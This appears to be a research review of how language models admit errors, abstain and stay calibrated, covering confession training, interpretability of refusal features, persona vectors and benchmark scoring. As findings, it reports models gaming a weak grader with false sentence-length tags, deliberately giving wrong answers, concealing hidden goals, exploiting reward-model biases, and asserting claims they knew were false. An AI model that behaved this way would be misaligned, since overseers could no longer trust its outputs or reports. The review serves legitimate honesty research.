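OpenAI researchers introduced a method in December 2025 that rewards a model for admitting its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model first answers the user as usual and then writes a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and standards its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty. The report does not affect the score for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps its reward for the answer and gets more for confessing.

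Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn this reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, cheating has the higher expected reward. But explaining how it cheated is much easier for the model than writing a real solution. If the grader accepts a truthful confession more than half the time and a false denial half the time, the model gets more reward by telling the truth.

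They tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader missed more of these failures as training went on. The same grader scored the confessions. It couldn't count well unaided, but it could check a specific admission about a specific sentence, and the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

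On other tests, a newer version of the training changed confessions little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, whereas before training it had often said it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

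The most important limitation for honesty about knowledge is that models were less likely to confess when they had made a mistake out of confusion than when they had knowingly broken a rule. Giving a false date that the model takes to be true is a mistake out of confusion. Rewarding candour can't reveal an error the model hasn't noticed, so the model also needs to get better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

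### Learning to admit errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues. In each one, the user asks a school-level factual question, the assistant answers, and the user asks whether the answer was true. The assistant always replies truthfully to this second question, but its first answer is wrong in half the dialogues, so the training taught the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, the trained model gave false answers 39% of the time, but it was correct 96% of the time when it said whether an answer was true.

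The researchers then tested whether this honesty spread to a very different situation, in which the model had been instructed to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having such a goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it and made almost no false admissions, for an F1 score of 0.98.

When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, with the wrong answers placed in the conversation, most of the effect disappeared. It partly returned when a prompt told the model to produce a false answer, which made the errors more like its own. This fits the earlier evidence that models treat their own text differently from text by others. Since the dialogues were the same, training on just any short, truthful dialogues probably would not have had the same effect.

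For the honesty to spread well, the admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues collected very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. In one version of the training data, the assistant correctly admitted that this answer was false, which contradicted the model's belief, and the honesty hardly spread. In the other version, the assistant called the wrong answer true and the correct answer false, as the model believed, and much of the effect returned.

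So the habit that spreads seems to be saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is right. A user who asks such a model "Are you sure?" will get a sincere reply, but sincerity doesn't protect against an error the model itself believes. This training makes the model's words fit its beliefs, while calibration training makes its confidence a better guide to when those beliefs are wrong.

Reduced obedience may explain part of the result. After the training, GPT-4.1 followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request in 61% of cases, down from 72%, and a less obedient model will also be worse at keeping a secret it has been told to keep. Li and colleagues think this contributed but doubt that it was the main cause, because the loss of obedience came from training the model to give false answers. Caution is also warranted because *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed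 for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found, in similar experiments on Qwen models, that a control set of ordinary instructions with nothing about honesty also produced high honesty scores.

### An honest character or an order to admit mistakes

Li and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of character and behaviour in this kind of training. They repeated the training with one of three system prompts attached to every dialogue.

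| Prompt during training | What it told the model | Effect on how much of the hidden goal the model later revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest character | It values honesty above all else, always admits mistakes and tells the truth even at a cost | More in two of four tasks |
| Honest behaviour | It admits mistakes in factual answers when the user asks | Nothing revealed in two of four tasks, or three in a harder version of the test |
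| Dishonest behaviour | It always insists that its first answer was right | More in one of four tasks |

The narrow order described the training examples most accurately, and it also did the most to stop honesty from spreading. This is plausibly because a model told to admit factual mistakes can fit every example by following the prompt, without becoming more honest in general. Similarly, when the user's message asked for insecure code, training on that code did not produce the broader bad behaviour. If the prompt instead describes an honest character, the admissions become one instance of something the assistant does everywhere, which is how honesty should spread according to the persona selection view.

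But the evidence for this interpretation is weak. The character prompt helped in only two of the four tasks. The same reasoning about explaining away also predicts two results that did not occur. A prompt that already calls for honesty should have reduced what the model learned, and the dishonest prompt should have produced the biggest gain because it left the most to learn. Li and colleagues call their results mixed. They used a single fixed seed for their main training. Given the results of Feng and colleagues, it would be good to repeat the training several times with each prompt, even though fine-tuning on fixed examples may vary less than reinforcement learning.

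The character prompt may also have worked because its instructions were broader. The honest character tells the truth even when this "conflicts with your other objectives", which nearly describes the later test, while the narrow order mentions only factual answers. A fairer comparison would include an equally broad order, such as to always tell the truth regardless of other instructions, without mentioning the assistant's character or values. If the character prompt still produced more honesty than that order, identity would be the better explanation.

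*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a second comparison, between incentives and principles given in a prompt, without any training. The researchers told models that they would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and added principles such as telling the truth, showing humility and not making assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it would have been right.

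The main measure is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld, minus the share of would-be right answers that it withheld. Version B would score 0.54, and Version C, which abstains at random, would score about zero. The announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking for a confidence score kept models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles further concentrated abstentions on questions the models would have got wrong. When the prompt only invited models to say "I don't know" if unsure, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions.

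The benefit wasn't universal. For GPT-5 mini, declining the questions with the lowest stated confidence scored slightly better than the full prompt at the same abstention rate (0.48 against 0.44). Principles in a prompt are also still instructions, not a lasting identity. But the principles of humility and truthfulness did seem to improve which questions the models declined, beyond what the payoffs achieved.

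Direct training is therefore enough to improve calibration substantially, and a developer who wants only better confidence scores on familiar kinds of question has little need to change the model's self-concept. The case for changing it is stronger in situations the developer didn't train on. Calibration training still leaves large errors there, and how developers describe the assistant during training may affect how far its honesty generalizes. So far, the evidence for this comes from models admitting to a hidden goal. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison between honesty presented as the assistant's character and honesty presented as an order, and measure abstention and calibration on unfamiliar subjects.

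## Measurements inside the model

A model that admits its mistakes may have taken on an honest character or only learned a narrower habit. Its answers alone rarely show which, but researchers can also look inside the network. If a model's character affects its honesty about what it knows, the mechanism that makes it decline to answer a question should be connected to the network's representation of that character.

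At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers. A *direction* is a fixed pattern across that list, and the activations can contain more or less of it. When a direction is active mainly in text of one recognisable kind, such as text about Texas, researchers call it a *feature* and give it a name. One way to find features is to train a second network to rebuild the activations $x$ from a few directions out of a very large collection:

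$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. For any given token, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. To steer with a feature, researchers add a multiple of $d_j$ to $x$. A large enough multiple can produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to answer a question or decline it. They approximated part of the network with 30 million features and graphed how these features activated or suppressed one another on each prompt. Because the graphs describe the approximation, they treated them as hypotheses and tested the main links by strengthening or weakening features in the real model. They found a satisfying account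 of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

One case concerns Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when it was given the sentence outside a conversation. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the Assistant apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

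In the conversation, features related to sport favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active when the Assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. They received input from features for unfamiliar names and from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the Assistant. Lindsey and colleagues infer that both inputs are on by default, so the model declines unless something stops it.

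When the question was about Michael Jordan, whom the model recognized, features related to him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. The table lists the interventions that Lindsey and colleagues describe in most detail.

| Features changed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, strengthened | Batkin's sport | The model names a seemingly random sport |
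| Known answer, weakened | Jordan's sport | The model sometimes answers with words like "Underspecified" |
| Unknown name, strengthened | Jordan's sport | Not enough to make the model decline |
| Known answer, strengthened | A paper by Josh Batson, a little-known author | The model invents an answer instead of declining |
| Known answer, weakened | A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | The model eventually declines |

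Without any intervention, the model credited Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, although the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. The mechanism therefore seems to respond partly to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. Making the model more cautious without improving this signal might have led it to decline the question about Karpathy, but also questions about equally familiar people that it could have answered.

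### The link to the Assistant

The evidence that the default depends on the Assistant persona is weaker than the evidence that recognition suppresses it. Lindsey and colleagues report direct positive connections from "Assistant" features to "can't answer" features in their graphs, but their reported interventions changed the known-answer, can't-answer and unknown-name features, not the Assistant features. They also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

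The Assistant features also may not represent a character at all. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as active across prompts in the conversation format, without linking them to modesty or caution. If a developer tells the model to play a neurosurgeon, the format stays the same, so these features might stay active while the character changes. The pickleball example doesn't settle this, because its prompt lacked both an Assistant and a question. The prompt was an unfinished sentence ending in "plays the sport of", and the natural way to complete it is to name a sport.

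The same paper has a better-documented case of training that attaches a disposition to the Assistant. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. One bias favoured poems ending with a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared outside the conversation format. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

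Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had tied the biases to the Assistant character. Training may have tied the habit of declining to answer to that character too. Even if it did, changing another of the character's traits, such as warmth, wouldn't necessarily affect how often it declines.

### Entity recognition before chat training

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a related mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. Part of it exists before a model is trained as an assistant. The researchers tested base models, which have had only pretraining, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

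They then compared how often each feature was active on the two groups. To find one that worked for every type of entity, they chose the feature with the best result on its worst type:

$$\text{unknown-entity feature} = \arg\max_j\, \min_t \left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right)$$

Here $f_{j,t}$ is the share of entities of type $t$ on which feature $j$ is active. The chosen feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A matching known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

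These features from the base model also affected the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost every question about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. These interventions were about twice the size of the model's activations. A second test avoided such large changes by removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, after which the model declined far less often. This is good evidence that the chat model normally uses the direction when it declines.

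Chat training therefore seems to have connected declining to answer to a signal the network already had. Google has stated that Gemma 2's training included examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucination. The base model had the signal without an Assistant persona, which suggests that a model doesn't need an identity to represent its own knowledge. The base model still needed some training before the signal led it to answer "I don't know".

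The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some carry facts from a name to the point where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Training that makes a model more cautious by strengthening this feature could therefore also make it worse at retrieving facts.

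Ferrando and colleagues found that steering the feature had much less effect on whether Gemma claimed to know an entity than on whether it declined to answer. When they asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only slightly.

In an earlier Gemma chat model, another feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, counting only questions the model had answered. In ordinary text, this feature is active where information is missing, such as in a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model may be applying a general concept of missing information to gaps in its own knowledge, in which case the signal need not be part of a representation of itself.

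### What the hallucination vector captures

Anthropic's persona vectors allow more direct tests of character than features for the conversation format. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain step by step how to extract one. The researcher writes instructions that call for a trait and others that call for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fail on either. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers:

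$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

To steer the model, the researcher adds the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average size of the activations at that layer, so $c$ sets the push as a fraction of their normal size.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to build a hallucination vector at every layer, and elicits hallucination by steering. What such a vector represents depends on the instructions being contrasted. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists some of these instructions. Those on one side call the model "a Hallucination assistant", with one adding that "Specificity is more important than accuracy", while those on the other call it "a helpful assistant".

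These prompts ask the model to invent things. A model can do that on request and still have a good internal signal of what it knows, so the vector may mainly represent a lower threshold for answering. It may also partly represent a detailed writing style, since the researchers average over whole answers and the invented ones presumably contain many specifics.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how much of that trait the model then showed. They also proposed steering a model towards an unwanted trait during training and stopping afterwards, to reduce how much training shifts the weights in that direction. The correlation makes the hallucination vector useful for spotting models that have begun to fabricate, but it doesn't show that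 fabrication depends on the rest of the model's character. It would be useful to test whether steering along the hallucination vector weakens the "can't answer" or unknown-entity features, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Both kinds of direction seem to come from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and found usable ones within the first 0.22%. Early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction) but could still steer the finished chat model. This supports the persona selection model, in which post-training draws on characters the network already represents. However, the study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, not hallucination.

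### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* describes a direction for the default character as a whole. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played 275 roles, with five prompts per role and 240 questions, and their activations were averaged for each role. The axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the roles the models fully adopted. It closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers near the Assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other.

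Several traits near the Assistant's end would suit an honest character, including "transparent" and "grounded" in Qwen. The traits closest to Gemma's default include "calm" and "conscientious". These are similarities between directions in the network, so they don't show that the Assistant is more transparent about what it knows.

Steering models away from the Assistant makes them describe themselves falsely. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be "Alex Carter", a developer with more than ten years of experience. This is similar to the invented credentials in Diep's experiments. However, a model could be wrong about what it is and still judge well which questions it can answer.

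The paper's main safety test keeps activations from falling too low on the axis. If $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ the chosen minimum, the change at each selected layer is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If the activations' component along the axis is below the minimum, the formula raises it to the minimum. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged. This cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

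None of these tests measures factual honesty. The knowledge test, MMLU Pro, records whether answers are right, not whether the model declines when it should or states a realistic confidence. The other experiments concern harmful replies and out-of-character behaviour. In one conversation, a user came to believe they had discovered a theory of AI consciousness. Qwen endorsed the theory, but hedged when the researchers replayed the conversation with the limit in place. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single conversation, and Qwen may originally have been flattering the user more than misjudging its own knowledge.

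In the paper, conversations about emotional problems and about the model's own nature moved all three models away from the Assistant, their default character, while coding and writing tasks moved them very little. If honesty about knowledge depends on that character, a model should become less well calibrated during therapy-like conversations. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same factual questions into therapy-like conversations and coding tasks and comparing the answers.

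### Training against a model's beliefs

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used persona vectors for eight traits, including overconfidence, to study what happens when training data contradict what a model believes. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical. They asked each trained model 50 neutral questions and measured how far its activations had moved along each vector. The largest shifts were towards overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism, and they grew as the training answers became more wrong.

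With mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions also rose, from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The models had learned to write wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers a higher probability. So training had changed what the models said without removing their ability to recognise the truth. A plausible explanation is that training a network to assert things it represents as false selects a character who is willing to do that.

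A second experiment supports this explanation. For each of 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two sets of training data containing the same false claim. They wrote one set under an instruction to assert the claim and never acknowledge that it was false, while the other set described a coherent world in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Models that still represented the true fact more strongly after training were also generally more misaligned.

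Li, Phuong and Tan found something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 to admit to false answers. Its honesty generalized well only if the admissions matched its beliefs. In both studies, whether a model's words match its beliefs seems to affect what it learns about honesty more than whether the words are true.

But the overconfidence result shows a change in activations and doesn't establish a change in calibration. A model could move along that vector because its prose has become more assertive, even if its confidence in particular answers stays the same. The vectors also failed to predict which of the two sets of false claims would do more harm, since both sets scored higher than true data on hallucination and dishonesty by similar amounts. In that comparison, the vectors seem to have detected that the data were false, which is useful but gives little indication of the character a model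 will learn from them.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

More direct experiments support the case for knowledge. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran and colleagues, March 2026) found that GPT-4o switches gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises, with the threshold at about 77%. Near the threshold, 10 more percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. But it left much unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit where 1 is perfect) of only 0.106.

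To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector built from 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of these the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on the other 25 it only weakly did. The vector was the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. Adding it made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest subtraction to 7.0% with the strongest addition. These changes were at most 6% of the activations' normal size, much smaller than those in the entity-recognition experiments, which makes it more likely that the vector affects abstention in ordinary use.

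Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for acting on it. This split is hard to interpret because the supposed cause is very close to the outcome it is meant to explain. They measured confidence as the model's preference for its best answer over abstaining, and the model abstains when that preference is negative. They also used this preference to choose the questions for the vector, so the vector could represent willingness to answer as well as confidence in the answer.

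The formula for abstention, $\sigma((T-C)/\tau)$, shows why confidence $C$ and the threshold $T$ are so hard to separate. Suppose steering adds the same amount $k$ to confidence on every question. Then

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-(C+k)}{\tau}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(T-k)-C}{\tau}\right)$$

so the model behaves exactly as if its threshold had fallen by $k$. Only a separate measurement of confidence, taken without an option to abstain, can tell the two apart. The finding that confidence measured this way predicts later abstention avoids the problem, and for that reason it is better evidence than the 67% figure.

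Another result is more compatible with self-concept having an effect. Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence in the model's output probabilities, and were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for the output probabilities. A model's assessment of its answer can apparently influence whether it declines to answer, even if the assessment isn't very accurate. A belief such as "I am bad at chess history" could affect that assessment, though the study didn't test this.

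The same group later studied where the confidence in output probabilities comes from. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches had more contrast. They set the size of the difference, so they knew how strong the evidence was. They measured confidence as the gap between the scores the model gave the two possible answers. Among equally difficult images, Qwen 2.5 7B was more often right when the gap was larger. As the images got easier, the gap grew on right answers and shrank on wrong ones.

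We would expect this pattern if one noisy measure of the evidence determined both the answer and the confidence. An error on an easy image usually means that noise pushed the measure just past the midpoint, so confidence should be low. When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers, and the accuracy of their remaining answers rose close to its maximum. In complex visual reasoning, confidence still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not appear.

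Qwen also had a bias unrelated to the evidence. In a task about the sizes of two circles, it answered "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were equally large. This shows that a model can have a good signal, as Qwen did, and still use a skewed rule to act on it.

### A threshold set by character

Character and knowledge could thus both affect abstention, with knowledge supplying the confidence signal and character setting the threshold. Take GPT-4o's threshold of 77% and its gradual switch (a $\tau$ of 20 points), and suppose that a bolder character lowered the threshold to 50%. The formula gives these chances of abstaining:

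| Threshold | Question with 60% confidence | Question with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 70% | 34% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% |

The bolder model abstains much less, but it is still more likely to decline questions on which its internal confidence is lower. It makes more errors, although its knowledge is the same and its internal confidence predicts correctness just as well. Character therefore has a large effect on the number of abstentions but none on the AUROC of internal confidence, so the effect an experimenter finds depends on which of the two they measure.

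The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this account fairly well. Input from the Assistant features would act as a threshold in every conversation, and recognition of a name would supply the signal that overcomes it. Instructions can also move the threshold, though imperfectly. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o how confident it had to be before answering, it was more cautious than instructed. With the required level at only about 46%, it abstained half the time even when it was 80% confident. The extra caution might come from its character, but it could equally come from training that penalised errors more than abstentions.

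Character could also affect the wording of an answer after the decision. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a single direction controls how much uncertainty a model expresses. Expressed uncertainty can differ from semantic uncertainty, which is how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Steering along the direction to match the two improved their agreement by 28.4%. A modest character might strengthen this direction on every answer, adding hedges without making them more informative.

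No published study seems to have tested whether a model's character sets its threshold for abstaining. Lindsey and colleagues did not intervene on the Assistant features, and the research on the Assistant Axis did not measure abstention on factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence signal and the instructed threshold, but not the model's character. A direct test would steer a model along the Assistant Axis or a trait vector and measure its confidence with and without the option to abstain. If character sets only the threshold, the abstention rate should change while the confidence measured without that option stays the same.

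Such a test might show that the confidence signal and the threshold are less separate than they are in the formula. *Where is the Mind?* cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction that represents a claim as true or false depends on the persona the model has adopted. The truth probes also moved in models trained to play historical figures, though by uncertain amounts. If a persona changes what the network represents as true, it could change the confidence signal as well as the threshold.

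## Benchmarks and developers' reports on released models

Most of the models that researchers can retrain or look inside are much weaker than the ones people use. Benchmarks and developers' reports cover the strongest models, including some trained on a detailed description of a character. But two released models never differ only in character, so a difference in honesty between them has many possible causes.

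### What post-training does to calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced two standard measures of self-knowledge. For P(True), the researchers gave a model a question and a proposed answer, then measured the probability it assigned to the answer being true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra output of the network to predict, before the model answered a question, whether it would get it right. Both measures predicted correctness better than chance. The researchers mainly tested pretrained models, so this ability did not depend on training as an assistant.

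Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, these looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the score a model gives to option $i$, the probability of that option is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which option comes first. For example, doubling the temperature changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. If this simple adjustment improves a model's calibration, the model has become overconfident in general, but its probabilities still mostly separate its better answers from its worse ones.

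The best-known example of calibration getting worse comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), whose measurements Kalai and colleagues reprinted. On a set of MMLU exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Calibration error alone can't show whether GPT-4 also became worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

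Moon studied four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After Moon fitted a temperature to each copy, the difference between the two stages almost disappeared. Calibration error then changed by −0.015 to +0.006, and AUROC, which measures discrimination, by −0.016 to +0.007.

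This stage of training therefore inflated the models' probabilities and left their discrimination roughly unchanged. The models had already learned to act as assistants in the earlier stage, so an Assistant persona alone can't explain the rise. Despite the rise, when a prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, all four families scored better after preference training than before. Judging post-training only by the calibration of these probabilities would miss this improvement in the models' decisions.

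### How current tests score "I don't know"

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) consists largely of questions that nobody could answer as asked, because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. A model does well by noticing these flaws, which is a different skill from knowing which answerable questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Even a very knowledgeable model can fail to notice them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at this, and that training models to reason at length made them worse, by 24% on average.

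SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions with one agreed answer. A grader marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among those attempted. With $N$ questions, $c$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + w}$$

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and an average of $2p$ to the numerator, where $p$ is the chance of answering correctly. This tends to raise $F$ when $p$ is greater than about $F/2$. A model with an $F$ of 0.6 therefore gains by answering any question it has more than a 30% chance of getting right, so SimpleQA still rewards a good deal of guessing.

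AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers 41 topics and doesn't let models search the web. Its main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as zero, so a guess raises the score on average only if it has a better than 50% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The table shows both scores for the three versions of a model from the earlier example, plus a fourth that never answers.

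| Model | Right / wrong / declined | SimpleQA score | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, answers everything | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.60 | 20 | 100% |
| Version B, declines where it is mostly wrong | 55 / 15 / 30 | 0.65 | 40 | 33% |
| Version C, declines at random | 42 / 28 / 30 | 0.49 | 14 | 48% |
| Always declines | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first two scores correctly rank Version B first. The hallucination rate ranks the model that never answers first, and it places Version C far above Version A, although Version C does not pick out the questions it should decline. The rate mostly measures how readily a model answers, though news reports often quote it as a measure of honesty.

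Learning more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, for a hallucination rate of 50%. A larger version learns 20 of the facts it used to decline and is otherwise the same. It now gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 75%, though it gives the same number of wrong answers.

### Recent results

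In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, with a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 37 wrong and declined to answer only 6, for a net score of about 20. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got just over half of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Both companies have released newer models since.

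Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then ranked first for both accuracy and the net index, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only fifteenth on the hallucination measure. These results are consistent because the hallucination rate is the share of errors among questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that knows a great deal has few such questions, so each error raises its rate more.

The fullest recent account from a developer is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. On the public part of AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, meaning 57 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. Since right and wrong answers together can't exceed 100, it got at most about 21 in 100 wrong. That is well below the figure for GPT-5.5, although the two results come from different sets of questions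 and test conditions.

Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was lower by less than the margin of error. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the extra answers were right about half the time, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right changes the net score by $2p-1$ on average, and the score hardly changed. A slightly lower confidence threshold for answering would have this effect if the old threshold was near 50%, because the extra answers would be those whose confidence was just below the old threshold. The result is not evidence that Mythos 5.1 has become worse at telling what it knows.

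Mythos 5.1's results on other measures of honesty were mixed. On MASK, it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure more often than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It complied with system prompts to assert that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It wrote in its reasoning that such claims were false but that the request would do little harm. In Anthropic's automated audit, in which other models tested it in about 4,100 scenarios, it invented the contents of files and messages less often than earlier models. It also made fewer false claims to have finished a task and was less sycophantic.

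This fits poorly with the idea that honesty is a single trait that rises or falls with a model's character. Anthropic trained both models towards the same constitution, but from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, honesty about completed work improved, honesty under instruction got worse, and the net score for facts stayed about the same. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 endorsed the constitution slightly more, but this evidently didn't lead it to abstain more often. However, the change was small, and much else differed between the models.

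Mythos 5.1 was less warm and less sycophantic than Mythos 5. This does match an earlier experiment, in which Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them agree more with users' mistakes. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but it expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging or moralising. Two pairs of models are only anecdotal evidence for a trade-off, but developers could easily check for it across all their releases.

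Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes gains in coding, computer use and scientific reasoning over Opus 5. In agentic tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and it rarely refused harmless ones. Because such a model's knowledge, reasoning and general readiness to comply have all changed at once, it is hard to tell which of them explains a change in how it responds when it doesn't know an answer.

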